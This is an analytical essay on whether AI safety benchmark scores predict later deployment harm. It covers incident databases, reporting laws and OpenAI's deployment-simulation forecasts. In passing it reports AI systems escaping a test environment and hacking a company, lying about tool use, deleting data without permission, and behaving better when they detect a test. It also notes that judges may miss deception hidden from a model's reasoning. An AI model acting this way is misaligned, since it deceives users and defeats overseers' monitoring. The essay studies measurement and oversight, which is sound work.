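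In a more reassuring paper, *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?*, Fine (2025) gave the same assessment to existing customers and new applicants at two large financial institutions, with 2,942 people in one study and 2,880 in the other. He used the same criterion for both groups, and selection had not narrowed the range of the applicants' scores. The applicants showed signs of managing the impression they gave, but the validity coefficients did not differ significantly between the groups. Concurrent coefficients corrected for range restriction would probably have overestimated the predictive ones, which fits Sackett's position.

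However, these people were consumers, and their reasons to exaggerate may have differed from those of job applicants. Samples of that size could also easily miss a difference of 0.05. The study is good evidence against a large gap between the designs, but it is consistent with the smaller losses in the pooled studies.

For the developer, the kind of test therefore matters more than the average over all tests. Evaluation awareness could have the same effect on a safety benchmark as faking has on a questionnaire, if some models recognise the test more often than others and behave better when they do. This could happen even though the benchmark, like an ability test, records behaviour rather than self-reports.

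### A change of time and a change of criterion

When psychologists compare the two designs for a given test, they usually keep the same kind of criterion, and this limit matters more for AI safety than any of the four objections. In one study, supervisors rate employees' work this month, and in the other, they rate recruits' work next year. The delay and the people tested differ, but both studies measure job performance. When a developer goes from red-team ratings to deployment incidents, the criterion changes too.

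The 1984 analysis suggests how much the criterion can matter. Average validity was 0.21 for productivity, about 0.26 for performance ratings, 0.36 for promotions and other changes of status, and 0.40 for performance on a sample of the work. That range of 0.19 is more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest averages for the three designs.

A test's validity can vary widely with the outcome it is compared against. General mental ability tests had an average correlation of 0.44 with grades and achievement, 0.22 with performance ratings and 0.14 with turnover. Evaluations by supervisors and peers also varied, correlating at 0.51 with later changes of status but only 0.21 with wages.

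These averages do not isolate the effect of the criterion, because they combine different jobs and designs, and the figure for wages rests on only 301 people. Some of the differences may also come from measurement error, because performance ratings, as Schmitt and colleagues note, are probably less reliable than records of wages or tenure. Still, these outcomes are all ordinary measures of success at work, so a supervisor's rating and a wage have more in common than an expert's rating of a model and a count of incidents among its users.

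Validating against later incidents instead of current red-team ratings changes both the time and the criterion, but the developer can test each change separately. To change only the time, it could have a new red team attack the same versions of the twelve models six months later, with the same instructions and hours. To change only the criterion, it could compare this month's benchmark scores with this month's production misbehaviour rates for the models already in use.

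Suppose the benchmark correlates at 0.80 with the experts' ratings today, at 0.75 with the new team's ratings in six months, and at 0.35 with incidents over the following half-year. If the measures are about equally reliable and all three correlations use the same models, the delay lowers the correlation by only 0.05, and the switch from ratings to incidents accounts for most of the drop. Repeating the red-team exercise more often would then do little to improve the forecast. The developer would do better to find out which incidents its experts never tried to provoke.

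The personnel studies are relevant mainly to the first drop, from 0.80 to 0.75. They give the developer some reason to expect only a small loss from the passage of time, provided the models do not behave differently when they are being tested. The developer could not estimate the size of the second drop from studies of job performance, even if concurrent and predictive results had agreed closely for decades.

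## Using later incidents as the outcome to be predicted

To measure how well its benchmark predicts harm, the developer needs a record of the deployment incidents involving each of its twelve models. There are public collections of AI incidents, and California and New York have passed laws that require some developers to report the most serious ones. But these records were not designed for comparing models, and a developer who just counts each model's entries can easily mistake the safer of two models for the more dangerous one.

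### How events enter the public collections

The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. Contributors submit reports, most of them news articles, and editors sort them into distinct incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, drawn from 5,866 submissions. By mid-November, incident numbers had reached 1828.

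The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) is much larger because it is mostly automated. Its news source processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then label each event as an incident, a hazard that could plausibly lead to one, or neither. In September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, including an Australian bank chief's warning about job losses and a debate over whether AI will make Bitcoin crash.

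The number of entries in an incident database can be much higher or lower than the number of harmful events they describe. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for the same year. Two of these summarised large numbers of conversations or chatbots, so by the team's count the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm.

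The editors' research also affects which events enter the database. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. About fifteen concern politics in Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about an election there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a company. Some of the new entries describe events from several years earlier, so the developer would have to select incidents by event date and allow time for late additions.

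### What developers must report by law

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this leads to death or injury;
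- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definitions but shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours.

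These thresholds exclude most of the incidents the developer would want to count. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the breach (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of this and similar cases only through independent researchers, government evaluators and disclosures by the companies involved.

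Even the incidents that qualify will be of little use for validation, because researchers won't be able to match them to a model's benchmark score. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. The European Union also requires reports of serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues note that no authority has a mandate to pool the reports or share them publicly.

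The United States had no broad federal requirement to disclose AI incidents in September 2026 (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). In October, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a process. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) connects this statement to an Anthropic test in which the company's model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website. Both this incident and the Hugging Face breach happened during tests, so developers should count such events separately from harm to users after release.

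### Counts without a denominator

Suppose that two models differ in how often they fail seriously and in how many people use them, and that 1 per cent of serious failures are reported.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 500 million | 20 million |
| Serious failures per million conversations | 2 | 10 |
| Serious failures | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reports | 10 | 2 |
| Reports per million conversations | 0.02 | 0.10 |

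Model A has five times as many reports as model B, although it is five times safer per conversation. A regulator concerned with total harm has good reason to look at A first, since it fails 1,000 times and B only 200. But a benchmark measures how a model responds to a prompt, not how many people use it. If the developer correlates benchmark scores with raw report counts, a good benchmark may appear to predict incidents poorly because the safest models are the most popular.

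The same confusion arises when people track one kind of harm over time. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that American conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot responded badly rose by two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60 to 33 per cent. These estimates are rough because the team applied OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. When they allowed for this uncertainty, their simulation gave only 59 per cent weight to the conclusion that use had grown but harm per conversation had not.

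### Uneven reporting

Dividing reports by the number of conversations ranks the two models correctly only if their failures are about equally likely to be reported. If journalists watch model A so closely that 5 per cent of its failures are reported, it will have 50 reports, or 0.10 per million conversations, the same rate as model B.

Small differences can compound into large ones of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI's part in it, a record has to survive, someone has to report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. If model B's failures have a 50 per cent chance of passing each filter, 1.6 per cent of them reach the database. If model A's failures have a 60 per cent chance, 4.7 per cent reach it, about three times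 the share.

Several studies of incident records describe where such differences come from. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analysed 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says that public attention to AI increases reporting, but that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. A model released during a wave of publicity would then look worse than an identical one released two years later. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in its records, so a developer that discloses its failures could look more dangerous than one that hides them.

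If the developer does not know the reporting shares, it can still calculate a range for the ratio between the models' true failure rates. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen with the share of incidents that go unreported. For example, if each model's reporting share could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 per cent, model B's true failure rate is between 1.25 and 20 times model A's. Leaving chance aside, model B therefore fails more often whatever the exact shares.

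### Which model, in which product

A benchmark score applies to one version of a model, but an incident report often names only a product. At least seven of the eleven chatbot incidents in Atherton's roundup have titles that name ChatGPT, which has run on many models, while one title names a specific model, GPT-4o. Some reports name neither a model nor a developer. In incident 1828, agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved.

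Harm also depends on what the deploying organisation builds around the model. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 reported incidents involving children and found that harm occurred most often alongside misuse and failures of governance or deployment context, not defects in the model. In one case, a weapons detector at an American school mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The error was ordinary, but nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded. With a confirmation step, the same detector might have caused no incident.

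The coders agreed only moderately about which failure was to blame (alpha 0.67), and Jiao and colleagues treat those findings as provisional. They did not compare benchmark scores with incidents, despite the paper's title. Their results suggest that the developer should record the product in which each incident occurred and, where possible, compare models used in similar products.

### Too few incidents per model

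Even with perfect attribution and equal reporting, 10 and 2 reports are too few to compare the models reliably. Model B's estimated rate is five times model A's, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 0.5 to 23, so the data are compatible with B being the safer model.

Small counts also limit the correlation across all twelve models. Suppose the models are used equally often, and their expected numbers of reports have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. True differences between models then contribute a variance of 4 to the counts. Chance adds about 4 more, because random counts of rare events have a variance equal to their mean. The reliability of the counts is therefore about 0.5, so even a perfect benchmark would have an expected correlation with the reports of only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

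### When a useful test prevents the incidents it predicts

A developer that finds a danger before release will normally fix it or stop the release, so the predicted incident never happens. Suppose ten of twenty models have a flaw that would cause an incident, and a benchmark flags eight of these ten and none of the other ten. If the developers released all twenty unchanged, the correlation between flags and incidents would be 0.82.

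If the developers instead repair the eight flagged models, the only incidents come from the two flawed models that the benchmark passed, and the correlation between flags and incidents is −0.27. The benchmark has helped to prevent eight of ten incidents, but anyone who saw only the flags and the incidents would think it did worse than chance. If the developers repair six of the eight, the correlation is 0.10.

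Correcting for range restriction can't recover the original relationship, because the developer has changed the outcomes and the correction only accounts for missing ones. An employer could hire some low scorers to see how they perform, but a developer can't responsibly release a model that it knows will help people make a nerve agent.

Retesting the repaired models gives each released version its own score, but in the example all twenty would now pass, and scores that don't vary can't correlate with incidents. A more promising approach is to study models whose developers never saw the score. Researchers could run a new benchmark on models released before it existed and compare the results with incidents already on record. The benchmark's designers should not base prompts on those incidents, because they would then be using the outcomes to build the test that is supposed to predict them.

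Developers also fix systems after release. If the first few reports lead to a new filter, later incidents come from a different system. The developer should therefore log the date of every change and count incidents separately for each version.

### Better study designs

The developer knows how many conversations each version has handled and can investigate failures that never reach the press. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same point about developers and deployers in general, and adds that outsiders cannot analyse data that stays inside the company. If the developer published incident rates for each version and product, with the number of conversations behind each rate, outsiders would have the denominator too.

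The benchmark score can also take account of use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the failure rate for each kind of request by how common that request is:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 84.8 per cent of requests for sexual content. These categories made up 0.05 and 5.93 per cent of WildChat conversations, respectively. The formula multiplies each category's unrefused share by its share of conversations, which gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request and about 900 unrefused sexual requests per 100,000 conversations. (The paper prints about 120 for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) The weighted figures still count answers rather than measure harm, and one bad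 answer about self-harm may matter more than hundreds about sex.

Near misses, which are failures that someone catches before they do damage, would provide many more events. If there were a hundred for every harmful event, twelve harmful events would come with 1,200 near misses. *Quantifying Automation Risk* cites aviation's confidential reporting system as a mature example of near-miss reporting and finds that practice in healthcare AI and content moderation is less standardised. Closer monitoring catches more near misses, so the developer should monitor all its models in the same way.

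Case-control studies suit rare outcomes because they start from the events. The developer could take 40 products in which a certain harm occurred and match each with three similar products in which it did not. Suppose the underlying model had scored badly on the benchmark in 24 of the 40 cases and 36 of the 120 controls. The odds of a bad score are 24/16 among the cases and 36/84 among the controls, so the odds ratio is 3.5. This design doesn't require a count of all conversations. The result still depends on which harms come to light, and the products are not independent if many run on the same model.

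A forecast written down before release prevents the developer from choosing a favourable outcome afterwards. For each model, the developer could state the probability of more than five reports of a given harm within six months, and the rules for counting them. Its score would be the average squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if there are more than five reports and 0 otherwise. If it gives 80 per cent for a model that exceeds five reports and 10 per cent for one that does not, its score is (0.04 + 0.01) / 2, or 0.025, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50 per cent. The developer should also compare its forecasts with ones based only on the number of users, because those may be accurate without any safety test.

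### The closest evidence: scores for software vulnerabilities

No published study appears to have correlated models' safety benchmark scores or expert red-team ratings with later incident counts. Benchmark developers are best placed to do so but may lack the information. Li and colleagues interviewed benchmark developers, who often did not know whether anyone used their published benchmarks. Those in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback instead.

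The nearest parallel is in computer security, where analysts use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. They base each score on set questions, such as how easily an attacker could reach the flaw and how much damage an attack would do. Like a red-team rating, the score is a structured expert judgement of how bad an attack could be. Many organisations fix the highest-scoring flaws first, which makes most sense if attackers tend to use those flaws.

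Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested whether severity scores predict which software flaws attackers exploit in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014). Their cases were flaws that attackers had exploited, according to the security company Symantec, and their controls were flaws with similar characteristics. They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high severity score was no better than choosing flaws at random. By their estimate, a policy of fixing high-scoring flaws reduced risk by about 4 per cent. Limiting the policy to flaws with a published demonstration of an attack raised the reduction to roughly 40 per cent, and limiting it to flaws for which criminals were selling attack tools raised it to about 80 per cent.

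The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), by contrast, is a statistical model trained on records of past attacks. It estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security teams that publishes both systems, compared them on 139,473 flaws in October 2023. Attackers exploited 3,852 of these over the following 30 days.

| Rule | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws among them | Share of all exploited flaws | Share of selected flaws exploited |
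|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82% | 4% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63% | 65% |

The severity score did help predict which flaws would be exploited. The CVSS rule selected 57 per cent of all flaws and 82 per cent of the exploited ones, whereas a random selection of the same size would have included about 57 per cent of the exploited ones. This result is more favourable to CVSS than Allodi and Massacci's, possibly because they compared flaws that were already similar in other ways. Still, a flaw selected by the CVSS rule was only 1.4 times as likely to be exploited as the average flaw, compared with 24 times for one selected by EPSS.

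The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts. The basic CVSS score measures severity, not the chance of an attack. EPSS is updated daily and can use information that appears after the CVSS score is set, such as newly published attack code. Organisations also tend to fix high-scoring flaws first, which may make those flaws less attractive to attackers and weaken the correlation. Both studies count only attacks that security companies detected.

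The results give the developer reason not to treat a rating of how much damage an attacker could do as a forecast of how often attackers will try. They also show that a good forecast may need a lot of data. EPSS can learn from thousands of exploited flaws a month, whereas the AI Incident Database added only 148 incidents in three months, spread across scams, robotaxis, court filings and chatbots.

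## Testing forecasts against behaviour in deployment

Reported incidents are too few to test a forecast well, but a company that runs a popular chatbot also has the conversations themselves. If one reply in 10,000 contains a certain fault, a random sample of 700,000 conversations will contain about 70 examples, whether or not anyone reported them. In 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used such samples in the kind of predictive study that the developer with twelve models has considered but not run. They forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use, then measured how often it did.

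### Simulating a release

The method, which they call deployment simulation, replays old conversations with a new model:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
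4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and have a judge model count how often it occurs. The resulting share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same judge with the same instructions on real conversations with the new model, and compare the two shares.

The prompts in a simulation occur in the same proportions as in real use, unlike those in a benchmark. They also look like real use. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that GPT-5.2 classed 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones.

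The simulation stops after one reply, so it leaves out the rest of the conversation the user and the new model would have had. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### Twenty categories and two rival forecasts

The team tracked twenty categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern unsafe content, such as hate, sexual content and replies that reinforce delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive behaviour, such as making up a tool's results. The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. More than half of the conversations were with GPT-5.4.

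The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the outcomes already existed. For GPT-5.4, it publicly registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and a revised set on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the team could not have adjusted the revised forecasts to fit them. However, OpenAI did not have the revised forecasts when it decided to release the model.

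The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The other uses Challenging Prompts, a benchmark that OpenAI publishes with its releases and which covers nine of the twenty categories. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the benchmark consists of real conversations that earlier models handled badly, and its error rates do not represent those in ordinary traffic. The developer might use this kind of automated safety evaluation to decide whether to release a model, so the comparison also tests how well a conventional benchmark predicts behaviour in deployment.

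### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may want to know only whether a fault will become more or less common. In the nine categories that both methods cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the three releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 per cent). Across all twenty categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of about 84 per cent of such changes.

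For help with violent wrongdoing, Challenging Prompts and the simulation gave opposite trends from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and only the simulation matched the direction of change in real use. The share of unsafe replies rose from 2.1 to 2.9 per cent on Challenging Prompts. It fell from 26.2 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies in the simulation and from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 in real use.

The 54 per cent for Challenging Prompts is close to chance, but the gap between the methods comes from only five cases. Three of these were in the extremism category. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to the benchmark's extremism prompts, so the benchmark forecast no change, which the team counted as a miss. Without these three ties, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. On the 14 smaller changes, Challenging Prompts did slightly better, with 9 right against the simulation's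 8.

The ties are still a weakness. Extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a benchmark on which every model has a perfect score could not have predicted that increase. But Challenging Prompts is only one kind of conventional evaluation. The 54 per cent is weak evidence about benchmarks built in other ways, and no evidence about expert red-team ratings, which the study did not test.

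### Predicting the rate

The team measured a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and measured rates by the smaller, so a forecast of 5 or 20 for a true rate of 10 is wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI reported a median error of 1.5, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and measured rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

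That correlation is weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than it seems, because some faults are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and anyone who had seen the figures for GPT-5.2 would have expected a large difference. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, calculated from the published rates, is 0.88 using the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecasts.

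The individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 include both close hits and bad misses. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
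| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

To compare the methods formally, the team scored each forecast rate p by how improbable it made the outcome. If the judge found the fault in K of N real replies, the loss is

−(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) / N,

and a lower loss is better. The simulation had a lower loss than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The team's main hypothesis, that simulation would beat unchanged rates, therefore found no support (p = 0.6567). Common faults carry more weight in this score, so the forecast for fabricated facts did more damage than the one for calculator hacking, although it was wrong by a much smaller factor.

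Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in the categories that mattered, those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It was closer than the unchanged-rates forecast in 8 of these 11 categories and in 3 of the other 9. However, a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because their rates changed, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be.

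A developer would rather know how far to trust the simulation when it forecasts a large change. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's measured rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of them. In the other three (the last three rows of the table), the simulation forecast a fall but the rate rose.

Comparing one simulation with another solves part of this problem. The simulation also underestimated harassment by GPT-5.2, at 37.6 against a measured 56.0. A developer that compares the simulated 37.6 for GPT-5.2 with the simulated 36.5 for GPT-5.4 would expect almost no change, which is much closer to the actual rise of 13 per cent. OpenAI's later system cards use this comparison for this reason.

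The simulation had a lower loss than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. The strength of the evidence for its advantage depends on the version of the forecasts. The p-values below are the probability of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against unchanged rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
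| 6 March, before release | 0.642 | 0.135 |
| 20 April, before the team saw the outcomes | 0.199 | 0.006 |
| Final, with two errors corrected | 0.657 | 0.047 |

The team found two errors after seeing the outcomes. One had weakened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. The other was a mistyped rate for fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the unchanged-rates forecast look worse. Because these corrections came late, the team does not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation. The only forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either rival.

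### The 21-fold miss and its cause

Calculator hacking means that a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer in GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, which was 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

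A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users send the new model different messages. To separate these causes, the team replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Apart from chance, any difference between that replay and real use must come from the environment, since the model and the messages are the same. The difference between replaying GPT-5.4's conversations and replaying GPT-5.2's comes from the messages.

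The two errors can partly cancel out. If the environment makes a fault look a third as common as it is and the old messages make it look twice as common, the forecast is only 1.5 times too low. For GPT-5.4, the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the main cause was the software it used to generate replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this.

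This is encouraging, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can guess what users will ask next year. But people probably used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2. A model with new tools could attract requests that don't appear in the old conversations, and the team warns that its results may not hold after such a change.

The median week-to-week variation in a single model's rate was larger than the median change from one release to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI adjusted its models' standing instructions during deployment. Some of the forecast error may therefore have had little to do with the new model. The team thinks replaying only the most recent conversations would have helped.

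Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the method can reveal unfamiliar faults. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that an automated search of simulated replies would have exposed it before that release. For GPT-5.4, a search of the real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The team concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003 per cent of replies. At that rate, the sample should contain about 20 examples. The conclusion assumes that the search never misses a fault with ten or more examples, but calculator hacking is weak evidence for this because it is only one fault and was fairly common.

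### The same judge before and after release

The judge model that produced the forecasts also measured the outcomes, so forecasts and outcomes can agree even when the judge is wrong. Suppose the true rate of a fault is 10 per 100,000 replies, and the judge catches half of these but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000. It will flag about 5 + 10 = 15 replies per 100,000. In a faithful simulation it will flag the same number, so the forecast will look perfect although two-thirds of the flagged replies are harmless. If the true rate then doubles to 20, the judge will flag 20, a rise of only a third.

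Ten of the twenty categories had measured rates below 20 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent could account for half or more of the flags in any of them. OpenAI had validated the judges for earlier system cards, but it cautions that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour and that its judge for fabricated facts has relatively low precision. For several other categories, the judge relies on the model's private reasoning. If a model deceived users without revealing its intent in that reasoning, the judge could miss the deception both before and after release.

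Expert labels for a sample of replies from both the simulation and real use would show whether the forecast holds for the behaviour itself as well as for the judge's ratings of it.

Even with perfect labels, the study would measure the model's behaviour, not harm. A reply that encourages self-harm counts the same whether the user closes the window or acts on it. The study did not connect any reply to a deployment incident, so it covers only part of the link between test scores and later harm.

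The sample also excludes business accounts, API use, Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT does not save to a user's history), and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data. People who plan to misuse a model may well prefer to use it in some of these ways. Like any predictive study, this one covers only models that the developer chose to release.

OpenAI developed the method, chose the categories and ran the test on its own products. Nobody outside the company can repeat the work because the conversations are private. The public registration gives some protection against selective reporting. To the team's credit, it also disclosed both errors, even though correcting them made its method look worse.

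### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders can replay WildChat, the public chats that Sheahan and Carroll used to rank models from several companies. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from these replies were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Using WildChat, the team also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

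Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat rates and real rates correlated at 0.65, and 95 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts are too rough for planning staff numbers, but they separate common faults from rare ones.

OpenAI's researchers also ranked the five models within each category, once by WildChat rate and once by real rate. The average rank correlation was 0.57 across 18 categories. Of the study's results, this is the closest to what the developer wants, because it tests whether a score that anyone could compute before release ranks models correctly after release. However, it is based on only five models from one company, and WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well because its users were talking to ChatGPT.

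WildChat was much less accurate for faults connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that the raw errors for six such categories were about 37 times larger than for the rest. This figure can't use the same measure as their averages, because the six make up most of the eight misalignment categories, whose average error was only 3.6-fold. The raw errors may include cases where WildChat produced almost no examples, which can make a ratio very large. It is still plausible that WildChat does worse on these categories, because short chats from 2023 seldom require a model to use tools.

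Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the judge, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. For concealed uncertainty, where the judge has to know what the model believed, the error roughly tripled.

### Coding agents and later releases

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent reads and changes files, and a new model may give different commands. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code from the time of the original task, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real.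 The judge chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time without these aids and 49.5 per cent of the time with them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

OpenAI used this approach on its employees' work with GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation indicated that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. This is a second success for the method, but a weaker test than the GPT-5.4 study, because some of the replayed tasks came from an earlier version of Sol.

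OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a more favourable forecast for the next model. In 54,218 replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Both models worked on the same tasks in the same simulated environment, so a flaw in the environment that affected them equally would not distort the comparison.

OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, based on replayed GPT-5.4 conversations, but then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. It has said that it will make such checks a priority. A developer who wants to know whether its forecasts are improving should keep each release's judge, instructions and software working until it has measured the outcome, even if it has already built something better for the next model.

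## Conditions for relying on a concurrent result as a forecast

OpenAI could check its forecasts against the conversations that followed each release, but the developer with twelve models has only a benchmark and expert ratings that agree with it. If the developer treats this agreement as a forecast for the thirteenth model, it relies on an unmeasured correlation between the benchmark and later harm. The correlations it knows or assumes narrow the possible values of that correlation only to a wide range.

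### What two correlations imply about a third

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with the experts' ratings, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with later harm. The benchmark's correlation with harm can then lie anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92, provided that all three correlations describe the same models. The interval is this wide because a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two arrows that represent the measures. The benchmark's arrow is 37 degrees from the experts' arrow, and the harm arrow is 60 degrees from it. The angle between the benchmark and harm arrows can be as small as 23 degrees, if they lie on the same side of the experts' arrow, or as large as 97 degrees, if they lie on opposite sides. These angles correspond to correlations of 0.92 and −0.12.

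The benchmark is certain to have a positive correlation with harm only if the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees, which is the same as

a² + b² > 1.

Here the sum is 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89. To pass, the developer would need a benchmark that correlates with the experts above 0.87, or experts whose ratings correlate with harm above 0.60. If the experts' correlation with harm stays at 0.5, the benchmark has to correlate with the experts at 0.98 to guarantee a useful correlation with harm of at least 0.3.

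The ends of the interval are unlikely in practice. The missing correlation equals

a × b + p × √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

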